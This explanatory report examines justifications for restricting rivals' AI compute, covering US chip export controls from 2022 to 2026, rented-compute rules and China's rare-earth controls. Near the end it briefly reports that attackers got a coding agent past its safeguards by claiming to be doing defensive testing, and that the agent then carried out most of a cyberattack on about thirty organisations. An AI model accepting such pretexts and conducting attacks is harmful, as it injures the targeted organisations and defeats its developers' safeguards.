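# Justifications for restricting rivals' AI compute and training runs

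## What can be restricted, on what grounds, and the premise of a race

Developers create advanced AI models through very large computations called training runs. A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers tune against huge quantities of data using thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs (FLOP). "Compute" usually means the computing power itself, whether a developer uses it to train a model or to run the finished model for users.

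Since October 2022, governments, and lately AI companies, have tried to limit how much compute others can get and what they can train with it. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, China has its own controls, and a leading American developer has asked the US government for tighter limits on its Chinese competitors. In this report, a "restrictor" is a party that imposes such limits or asks for them. Restrictors usually cite some danger, and usually add that they are in a race they must not lose.

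### Why compute is the usual target

Someone who wants to hold back a rival's AI work could in principle target its data, algorithms, researchers or chips, but in practice nearly always targets chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, traced this to four properties of compute: outsiders can detect it, its owner can exclude others from it, anyone can measure it, and very few firms make it. They rated compute high on all four properties and no other input to AI high on any.

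A large training run can be detected because it needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, draws dozens of megawatts or more, and produces heat that must be removed. For Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), researchers measured chillers and cooling towers in satellite images of 13 American sites, checked the results against building permits, and estimated how much computing each site could hold. The method also works on a rival's sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used American AI chip. But satellite images don't show which model is training inside a building, and Sastry and colleagues conceded that a determined state might put a data center underground.

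Access to chips can be restricted because they are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while one person uses it nobody else can. A published algorithm is harder to restrict because it costs almost nothing to copy. The American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method, but failed. Chips also have a measurable speed, so legislators can write a threshold into law.

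A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and a single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies held over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and rented capacity.

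Restricting compute is still an imperfect way to restrict AI, partly because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues replied in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter account of the same research, that the most capable models will still need the most chips as long as scaling keeps improving performance. That helps a restrictor who cares about who is ahead, but is much less help to one who worries about a fixed level of ability that takes less compute to reach every year. Some powerful specialised systems also never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the operations that went into GPT-4. Heim and colleagues also invited readers to be suspicious, since several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.

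### Where a restrictor can act

Restrictions on a rival's AI can apply at several stages of production, from chip manufacturing to the delivery of answers to users.

Of the things that can be restricted, chipmaking equipment is the furthest up the supply chain. A country that cannot buy the machines has to spend many years learning to build them. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that China was still well behind ASML on the most advanced type.

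Governments usually restrict chips through export controls, laws that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to certain countries, companies or people. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, imposed controls on advanced AI chips bound for China, and on chipmaking equipment, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule set a presumption that officials would refuse most licence applications. Under the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge applications for some chips case by case.

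A company that cannot buy chips may still rent time on someone else's. Until recently, American law did not clearly cover this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau's guidance had been that a firm providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so exports nothing. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units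 of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

Restrictions can also apply to a finished model, which is a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without paying for the training. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

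Even when a developer keeps its model's weights private, a restrictor can limit who uses the running model and what they do with its outputs. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American developer, to get a licence before any foreign person used its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Outputs matter because they can be used for distillation, which is training one model on a stronger model's answers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, found the practice widespread in Chinese industry. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and it cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do.

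Last, a restrictor can target the training run itself. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that a foreign firm that trains a model for a Chinese company could be added to the American trade blacklist if the model might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to lawyers writing in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Heim and colleagues discuss a more speculative option, a cryptographic "start switch" shared among several parties so that a risky run could begin only with their joint consent. Unlike nearly every other measure on the list, a shared switch could also bind the restrictor.

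Where a restriction applies affects what a rival loses and when. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that cutting off model outputs slows the refinement of existing models fairly soon, while cutting off rented compute hinders the large training runs for the next generation.

### Five grounds for restriction

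Restrictors offer reasons of roughly five kinds, and most actual justifications mix them.

One ground for restriction is military danger. In the 2022 rule, the Bureau cited China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. A second is loss of control or misuse, meaning either that developers cannot stop an AI system from pursuing ends they did not intend, or that someone uses a system to do serious harm. The June 2026 order to Anthropic reportedly followed the discovery of a way around the safeguards on its models' hacking abilities. A third is the character of the rival's government. The Bureau wrote that China uses AI surveillance on its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". A fourth is wrongdoing, such as theft or smuggling. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms whose distillation crossed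 into theft of intellectual property. The last is advantage for its own sake. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

Each of these grounds would justify a different restriction. Military danger concerns how chips are used. If officials could reliably tell a hospital's order from a weapons laboratory's, they could approve the hospital's. The Bureau argued for a broad rule because China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, makes the two hard to tell apart. Loss of control concerns the system itself, whoever trained it. Objections to a government's character concern who holds the technology, so good behaviour with a particular shipment of chips does not answer them. Wrongdoing concerns an act and the people who committed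 it. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. That is a reason to act against Megaspeed, but it has no obvious bearing on a firm that bought its chips lawfully. If the ground is advantage, any progress by the rival counts as a loss, so there is no natural point at which to stop adding restrictions. Sullivan explicitly announced the end of the older American policy of staying a couple of generations ahead.

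### What the race premise adds

The race premise is the claim that rivals are competing to reach powerful AI first and that coming second would be gravely harmful. Someone could accept the claim about competition without the claim about the stakes, or the reverse. Many companies, for example, race to sell the same product when the loser risks nothing worse than lost sales.

Those who favour restrictions seldom use the premise of a race by itself. They usually attach it to one of the five grounds, which changes the ground. When the ground is military danger, a shipment that would give a missile designer some help becomes a step towards a lasting military lead. When it is the character of a government, the concern shifts from how a state treats its own citizens to what it might do to everyone else if it won the race. When it is loss of control, the lead itself becomes a safety measure. The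 Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* presents, and then criticises, the argument that a country a few years ahead has a "cushion" in which to develop AI carefully, whereas a close race pulls effort away from preventing harm and towards quick gains in ability.

The premise of a race also changes wrongdoing as a ground for restriction. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic urged tighter export controls in July 2026 because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. The injury there is a shrinking lead, apart from any lost revenue. The premise probably matters most when the ground is advantage for its own sake, because it makes a lead look like protection against disaster when it would otherwise be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial or national self-interest.

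In every case, the premise of a race leads to the claims that action is urgent and that restraining oneself is useless. In 2022 the Bureau noted China's announced intention to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions when it put the chipmaking controls into force without prior public notice and comment. Sullivan described a competitor "determined to overtake" the United States and willing to spend almost without limit. If that is right, an American developer that slows down only changes who builds the dangerous system first. The premise therefore supports restricting the rival and excuses the country imposing the restrictions from restricting itself. People who have looked at the evidence disagree about whether such a race exists.

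### Five questions to put to any restriction

A justification can fail in more than one way, so it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. Is the harm real?
2. Does the restriction prevent it?
3. Would less do?
4. Would the restrictor accept the same rule?
5. How does the restrictor use the time it gains?

It matters whether the harm is real, because a restriction is certain to hurt some people, while the harm it is meant to prevent is usually a forecast. The Bureau itself acknowledged that chipmaking machines serve health care and communications as well as weapons programmes. Withholding the machines therefore hurts civilian users too. The Cairo Review compares AI policy with the politics that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and warns that a sense of crisis makes it hard to judge threats well.

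Even a real harm does not justify a measure that fails to prevent it. A company that cannot buy chips may smuggle them, rent them, distil someone else's model, or wait for a domestic supplier. Sellers adapt too, and Nvidia designed its H20 chip specifically to fall within the American limits. The case for a restriction therefore depends on how much harm it prevents once everyone has adjusted to it.

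Proportionality means asking whether a milder restriction would be enough. Heim and colleagues would leave small-scale computing alone and reserve advance restrictions for harms too large for victims to be compensated afterwards. They also suggest exporting chips that can connect at high speed to only a few other chips, which would allow ordinary work but hinder giant training runs. Nobody made such chips when they wrote, but the idea shows how much room there is between free sale and a ban.

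Asking whether a restrictor would accept the same rule is a way to check whether it is acting on its stated reason. A restrictor that fears nobody can control very powerful AI appears to have a reason to limit its own training runs too. One that would refuse the rule may still be sincere, but it then needs to name a difference between itself and its rival, which other people can examine.

Often a restriction can only delay a rival. Lin reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, might slow from a major release roughly every six months to less than one a year if it lost all its overseas compute. For someone worried about loss of control, that delay is valuable if the leader uses it to make AI safer, but it is much less clear what anyone gains if the leader uses it to train a stronger model sooner.

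### Three objections when the restrictor is racing too

Many of those who restrict rivals' AI development are themselves trying to build the most powerful AI they can. Critics raise three objections to this, which are easy to confuse but need different answers.

The objection from acceleration is that the restriction speeds up the race it was supposed to make safer. It draws on the security dilemma in international relations, in which one state takes steps it regards as defensive, another sees a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported a Chinese warning of "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that "coercion invites exit" and offer satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny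 its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe and China each built their own system. The objection concerns the restriction's effects, so it doesn't depend on whether the restrictor is honest. It fails if the rival was already going as fast as it could.

The objection from equal application is that the reason given for restricting a rival also applies to the restrictor. If nobody knows how to keep very powerful AI under control, the restrictor's own laboratories pose the same danger. The restrictor can answer by pointing to a relevant difference, such as more careful safety work or a government that courts and voters can check, but the difference has to be real and large enough to justify restricting only the rival. Someone who accepts the objection could conclude that both sides should stop, rather than that the rival should be left free.

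The objection from standing concerns who makes the demand. If a driver doing ninety shouts at another driver to slow down, he may be right about the danger, but the other can still reply that he is in no position to say so. Philosophers say the first driver lacks "standing". More argument about the danger won't help him, since nobody has disputed it, but slowing down would. Likewise, a restrictor that slowed its own AI development would go a long way towards meeting this objection, though that might do nothing about acceleration if its rival had already decided to build its own chips.

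## American controls on chips for China, 2022 to 2026

The American controls on chips for China are the largest attempt so far to limit a rival's AI, and the best documented, because the Commerce Department publishes its reasons with each rule. Two administrations have rewritten the controls several times since October 2022, and their reasons have changed too.

### What the October 2022 rule barred

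Earlier American controls depended mostly on the buyer. A chip company could not freely supply a Chinese weapons laboratory on the government's trade blacklist, the Entity List, but it could sell the same chip to a Chinese search engine company. The October 2022 rule required a licence to send any buyer in China a chip above a certain performance, a computer containing one, or equipment for making advanced chips.

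A chip crossed the performance line if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Both matter for training, in which thousands of chips work on one model and constantly swap results. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI training, scored just under 5,000 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

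Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also claimed authority over advanced chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which means nearly all of them. It required Americans to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory produce advanced chips, even if they could not know what the chips were for. It was more lenient with factories in China owned by American or allied companies, judging their applications for equipment case by case.

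The Bureau supported its military justification with fairly specific evidence about some buyers. It put stricter terms on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Officials had linked four of these to supercomputers believed to serve nuclear weapons work, and another five to very large computers with military users. The case for extending controls to every buyer in China rests on the argument that military-civil fusion prevents outsiders from reliably telling civilian orders from military ones. The Bureau also quoted an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. This suggests that China is arming, but it is weak evidence for restricting chips, because the United States designed most of its own arsenal on computers far slower than anything the rule restricts.

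### Military use or general advantage

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave his speech about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" three weeks before the rule came out. He did not limit this goal to weapons. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. From this he concluded that export controls could be more than a preventive tool and could serve as "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

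The rule's scope cannot establish whether the military justification was the real reason or a cover for seeking general advantage from the start. The rule gave a Chinese company no reliable way to win a licence by proving a civilian purpose. One would expect this if the aim was to hold back Chinese AI as a whole, but a rule based on the argument about military-civil fusion would be just as broad.

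In its October 2023 revision of the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress declared that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing. Under that definition, general advantage is a security interest, and the government does not need to show that a particular chip would end up in a particular weapon. A new rule in January 2026 opened with the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and gave less prominence to weapons and surveillance, the main subjects of the 2022 text.

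Supporters of the controls can reply that the two grounds can't be separated in the case of AI. A model that writes good software can also find security flaws in an enemy's network, and a model that plans deliveries for a retailer can plan them for an army. If military strength follows from general AI ability, a country that wants to limit the first has to limit the second. This is a reasonable argument, and probably the best one for the controls as they stand. But it is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's 2023 description of its approach as "calibrated" and focused on a few key technologies. It implies that the policy works by slowing Chinese hospitals, universities and software companies, so the harm to them is not just a side effect.

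### The 2023 revision

Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but fell outside the controls because they exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Chinese companies bought them in large numbers.

In October 2023, the Bureau replaced its test of connection speed with a test of "performance density", which is a chip's processing performance divided by its area (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And an Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Without this test, a designer could escape a limit on total performance by splitting one large chip into several small ones. The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to make it harder to route chips through a third country, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

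The Bureau of Industry and Security published its replies to industry objections along with the revision. One commenter complained that small companies could not follow the rules and were refusing lawful sales to be safe. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap that American companies left. The Bureau replied that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and was making the controls as focused as it could. It told those who had wanted a longer notice period that six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. That is a good reason for acting quickly, but the lack of notice also meant that nobody outside the government's own advisory committees could test the Bureau's reasoning before the rule took effect.

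### Rationing chips to everyone else

A week before President Biden left office, his administration expanded its chip controls beyond China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions.

The exceptions sorted countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Buyers in eighteen allied countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy unlimited chips. Officials would by default refuse sales to China and the other countries under an American arms embargo. Every remaining country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that made security commitments to Washington could get up to twice that. The law firm Hughes Hubbard &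 Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) called this a "global rationing system" and noted that the countries with capped allocations included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set a cap on advanced chips for Poland, a NATO member that nobody had accused of misusing them. It reasoned that any advanced chip or model sent abroad carries some risk of theft or diversion to a hostile country, even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. A country could therefore face a limit because of what somebody else might do with chips on its territory. Later events in Southeast Asia showed that the risk is real, but a cap on a whole country is a crude way to manage it. The Bureau evidently thought more targeted controls were possible, since a company in the middle group that accepted strict security conditions could obtain more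 than six times its entire country's allocation, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed. If those conditions make such large sales safe, it is hard to see what the country cap adds, except pressure to accept them.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the rule also let American and allied companies get a single authorisation to build data centres in most countries, but required them to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The Bureau's stated reasons included American leadership as well as the risks of weapons and surveillance.

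Its control on the weights of the largest closed models divided countries in much the same way. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that officials would presume approval for the same eighteen allies and refusal for everyone else, unless an exception applied. The control also covered some models trained abroad with restricted American chips, but not open-weight models, which anyone can download. The American government had not come closer to restricting finished models as it restricts chips, but it never enforced the rule. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and did not replace it for eighteen months.

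### Banning a weaker chip and selling a stronger one

Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of about 2,400, roughly a seventh of the H100's, kept it under the 2023 limits. But it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which makes it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

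In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 for a 25% fee. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory. Within eight months, the administration went from blocking one chip to permitting another with more than six times its processing performance.

The Bureau's January 2026 rule set out a procedure for applying this decision. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second now qualify for case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely, and existing bans on military use still apply.

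The 25% fee on H200 sales does not make the chips less useful for designing missiles. If H200s would seriously help the Chinese military, the government is taking a share of the proceeds from a dangerous sale. If they would not, the earlier ban on the much weaker H20 needed another justification. Conditions on end use do not resolve this problem, because the Bureau's whole case for a countrywide rule in 2022 was that such conditions fail in China. Either that claim was too strong, or officials are now relying on safeguards they have reason to distrust.

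A better defence is that the United States keeps its advantage. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and the volume cap keeps China's supply below America's. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions should ensure that the buying country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for looser controls, saying that American companies competing abroad would help hold off their Chinese rivals. These arguments are consistent, but they are very close to the "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan had declared obsolete in 2022.

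The H200 sales make the military danger harder to cite as a reason for restricting anyone else. A Malaysian data centre operator can fairly ask why it may not rent to a Chinese company the same kind of chip that Nvidia may ship to that company's headquarters. But the sales do not show that the danger was invented. A new administration may weigh it differently or make a mistake, and critics of the H200 decision say it made one.

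### Renting chips abroad

Renting computing time became the main lawful way around the controls. The 2023 rule barred sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere, but companies interpreted it as allowing a Singaporean or Malaysian firm to buy the chips and sell computing time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) observes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips.

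Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting chips, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to equip data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026. The suspected diversion is separate from this rental business, because moving chips into China without a licence would have been illegal throughout. Nvidia says that it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Commerce Department blacklisted the company in November 2026. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned that month after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom some suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He disputes the suspicion, and Nvidia's board has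 since reinstated him.

The rule on overseas data centres came out during this scandal. The Commerce Department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that such a statement was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end.

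This measure limits training itself more than any earlier American one. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials said the aim was to stop Chinese-headquartered companies from using American chips to train advanced models. They listed weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation among the dangers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a supplier also needs a licence if someone else uses the rented chips to train a model and then provides it to a Chinese company.

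The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to one data centre or to several that share work. A data centre exceeds it with 758 Nvidia H100s. National Law Review calculates that fewer of Nvidia's newer chips would be needed, either 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Four of Nvidia's latest server racks also exceed the threshold.

This threshold is low if the target is the largest training runs. At the 40% or so of a chip's top speed that developers typically get during training, 758 H100s performing 16-bit operations would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began. In three months they could perform about a fortieth of that. The threshold is therefore not a narrow control on dangerous training runs, because it affects many Chinese companies that could not train a frontier model with the capacity they rent. A low threshold does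 make it harder to assemble a large run from many small rentals, and officials also wanted to limit the running of advanced models.

Licences are available case by case, with no presumption of refusal. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face export restrictions. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows each user, because the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that they do not pose the same threat. This sensible exemption assumes that a supplier can tell what a Chinese customer is doing with general-purpose chips, which the 2022 rule treated as close to impossible.

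Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The Bureau also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that stricter terms for chip manufacturing will immediately disrupt many Israeli chip designers, although they are not regarded as suppliers to the Chinese military.

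The rule faces two legal problems. First, the WilmerHale lawyers noted that the Bureau had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate rented computing. The Bureau has now acted without those powers. Second, according to National Law Review, officials maintain that the 2023 rule already barred supplying chips to a data centre used mainly by Chinese companies. That would make some past sales unlawful, although the published guidance had led companies to think they could rent out capacity.

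The rule covers only data centres outside the United States, which leaves one large gap. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in Virginia or Texas falls outside the rule's text, because those chips have never left the country.

### How much compute China has obtained

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report on licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. The number that arrived may be much smaller than the number approved, because Beijing has limited its companies' purchases of American chips. The approved total is still striking compared with the limits in the government's own rules. The table converts the total and the limits into H100-class chips, on the generous assumption that every licensed chip was as powerful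 as an H200.

| Quantity | Approximate number of H100-class chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese rental at one overseas data centre that triggers a licence (November 2026) | 758 |
| Yearly purchases per customer without a licence under the Diffusion Rule | 1,700 |
| Default allocation for a middle-group country under the Diffusion Rule | 50,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |
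| Shipments approved for Chinese companies in about six months | up to 900,000 |

In about half a year, the administration approved up to eighteen times as many chips for Chinese companies as its predecessor would have allotted to India by default. It then required a licence to rent those companies chips in Kuala Lumpur, even for roughly 1/1,200 of the number it had approved.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged the co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, and two other people associated with the company with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and the rest of the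 server, that would be around a million chips. The conversion is rough, since newer chips draw more power and do more computation, but it suggests that illegal supply has been of the same order of magnitude as licensed supply.

Rented capacity adds to China's total. The Institute for Progress estimated that it could reach a quarter of China's AI compute, but made that estimate before the new rule. Epoch AI credited Chinese companies with about 5% of the world's AI compute. Adding smuggled and rented chips would raise that share, but would probably still leave China far behind the United States.

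Tests of Chinese models also point to a gap. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. Kimi K3 never achieved full control when tested on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's browser, while the best closed models did so on about 20. It completed an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to compare what the models can do, so ordinary users would see a smaller difference.

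Such tests show a gap in one field, but not that chip controls caused it. American companies were already ahead before October 2022. They also have more money, and some had a head start of several years. Isolating the effect of the controls would require knowing how good Kimi K3 would have been if Moonshot could have bought any chip it wanted.

### Whether controls slow China or build up its chip industry

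The strongest evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies is what they do to avoid them. Smuggled servers cost more than ordinary ones and come without the manufacturer's support. Companies that rent computing power in Malaysia have to trust a foreign operator with valuable work. They would probably not accept these drawbacks if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. The November rule has already had effects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, and that Nvidia has told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

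Opponents of the controls think the delay is real but temporary, and that it sacrifices a lasting American advantage. A Chinese chipmaker used to have to persuade customers to give up Nvidia. The controls give it those customers, along with the revenue and practical experience it needs to improve. Huang makes essentially this argument for selling, and he has an obvious interest in it. Another part of industry made the same argument in 2023, when it warned the Bureau that Chinese products would fill the gap.

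China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up a national investment fund for the purpose in 2014, so the effect of the controls is only what they added to that effort. Demand was never the only constraint. Chinese companies still make only a small fraction as many advanced lithography machines as ASML does, and chip factories can't expand without machines, however many customers they have. The controls on equipment are therefore a large part of what keeps the controls on chips from backfiring by strengthening China's chip industry. If China overcomes its shortage of equipment, the protected market that Washington has created for Chinese chipmakers will matter much more.

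Much of the disagreement is about timing, so supporters and opponents of the controls could agree on every fact about lithography machines and still reach different conclusions. If the next two or three years of AI development will decide most of what matters, a delay now is worth a lot, even if it means a stronger Huawei in 2032. If AI's effects build up gradually over decades, the United States is trading long-term influence over China's supply of chips for a fairly short delay.

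The H200 sales are an awkward compromise between these views. They give China compute in the years when supporters of controls would most want to withhold it. They would slow Chinese chipmaking only if Chinese companies bought American chips freely, which the Chinese government has been reluctant to allow.

### The five questions

There is good evidence for at least part of the harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, with the AI carrying out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at such a scale. Chinese state hackers will use powerful AI if they can get it. But chip controls had no bearing on this case, because the model was American and the attackers got past its safeguards by telling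 it that it was doing defensive testing.

The controls have probably greatly reduced the compute available to Chinese developers, and have certainly made it more expensive and less reliable. They have not kept advanced chips from China's military, which needs far fewer than a company training a frontier model. If a million restricted chips did get through, officials can't be confident that a weapons laboratory failed to get the few thousand it wanted. The controls are therefore better suited to limiting China's AI industry than to stopping the military uses that the Bureau described in 2022.

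Location checks would be a milder and better-aimed measure. Reuters reports that Nvidia has built optional software that could indicate which country a chip is operating in. The company opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory. Such checks would address diversion directly, and a government that knew where chips were would have less reason to ration chips to Poland or require a licence for every Malaysian buyer. They would not stop a licensed Chinese buyer from misusing the chips. That would take inspections inside China, which Beijing is unlikely to accept.

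The United States would not accept the same rule if it were applied to its own computing. The Bureau objected in 2022 to China's use of advanced computing for military planning, logistics and autonomous weapons, all of which the American armed forces also pursue. To defend the difference, an American official has to appeal to the character of the two governments, as the 2022 rule does when it cites surveillance without regard for human rights. That argument may be sound, but it is hard to reconcile with licensing 900,000 chips for companies under the Chinese government's authority.

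None of these rules commits anyone to use the time gained for a particular purpose. The Diffusion Rule came closest because it set security requirements for storing model weights, but those protected the lead from theft without slowing anyone down. The January 2026 rule makes exporters certify that sales to China will not delay deliveries to American customers. American developers can use whatever time the controls give them to train larger models sooner, and the rules help them get the chips to do it.

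## China's controls on rare earths and its limits on buying American chips

American chip controls rest on the general claim that a government may withhold a product its industry dominates, even one made abroad, if the product could strengthen a rival's armed forces. In October 2025 China made the same claim about rare earths, and American officials were outraged.

### What China announced in October 2025

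Rare earths are seventeen metals that are hard to separate because their chemistry is similar, and China does most of this work. *Officials Blast China Over Rare Earth Minerals, Reflecting Escalated Trade Tensions* (Clayton, 2025) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's estimate that China controls 70% of mining and as much as 95% of processing.

Since April 2025 China had required export licences for seven rare-earth metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which help strong magnets work at high temperatures. On 9 October its Ministry of Commerce extended the controls to more of the metals, along with processing technology, battery materials and industrial diamonds. The most far-reaching measure, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied licensing to goods made outside China, including certain magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets. A foreign company would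 need a Chinese licence to export these if the seven metals from Chinese sources made up at least 0.1% of an item's value, or if the item was made with Chinese rare-earth technology.

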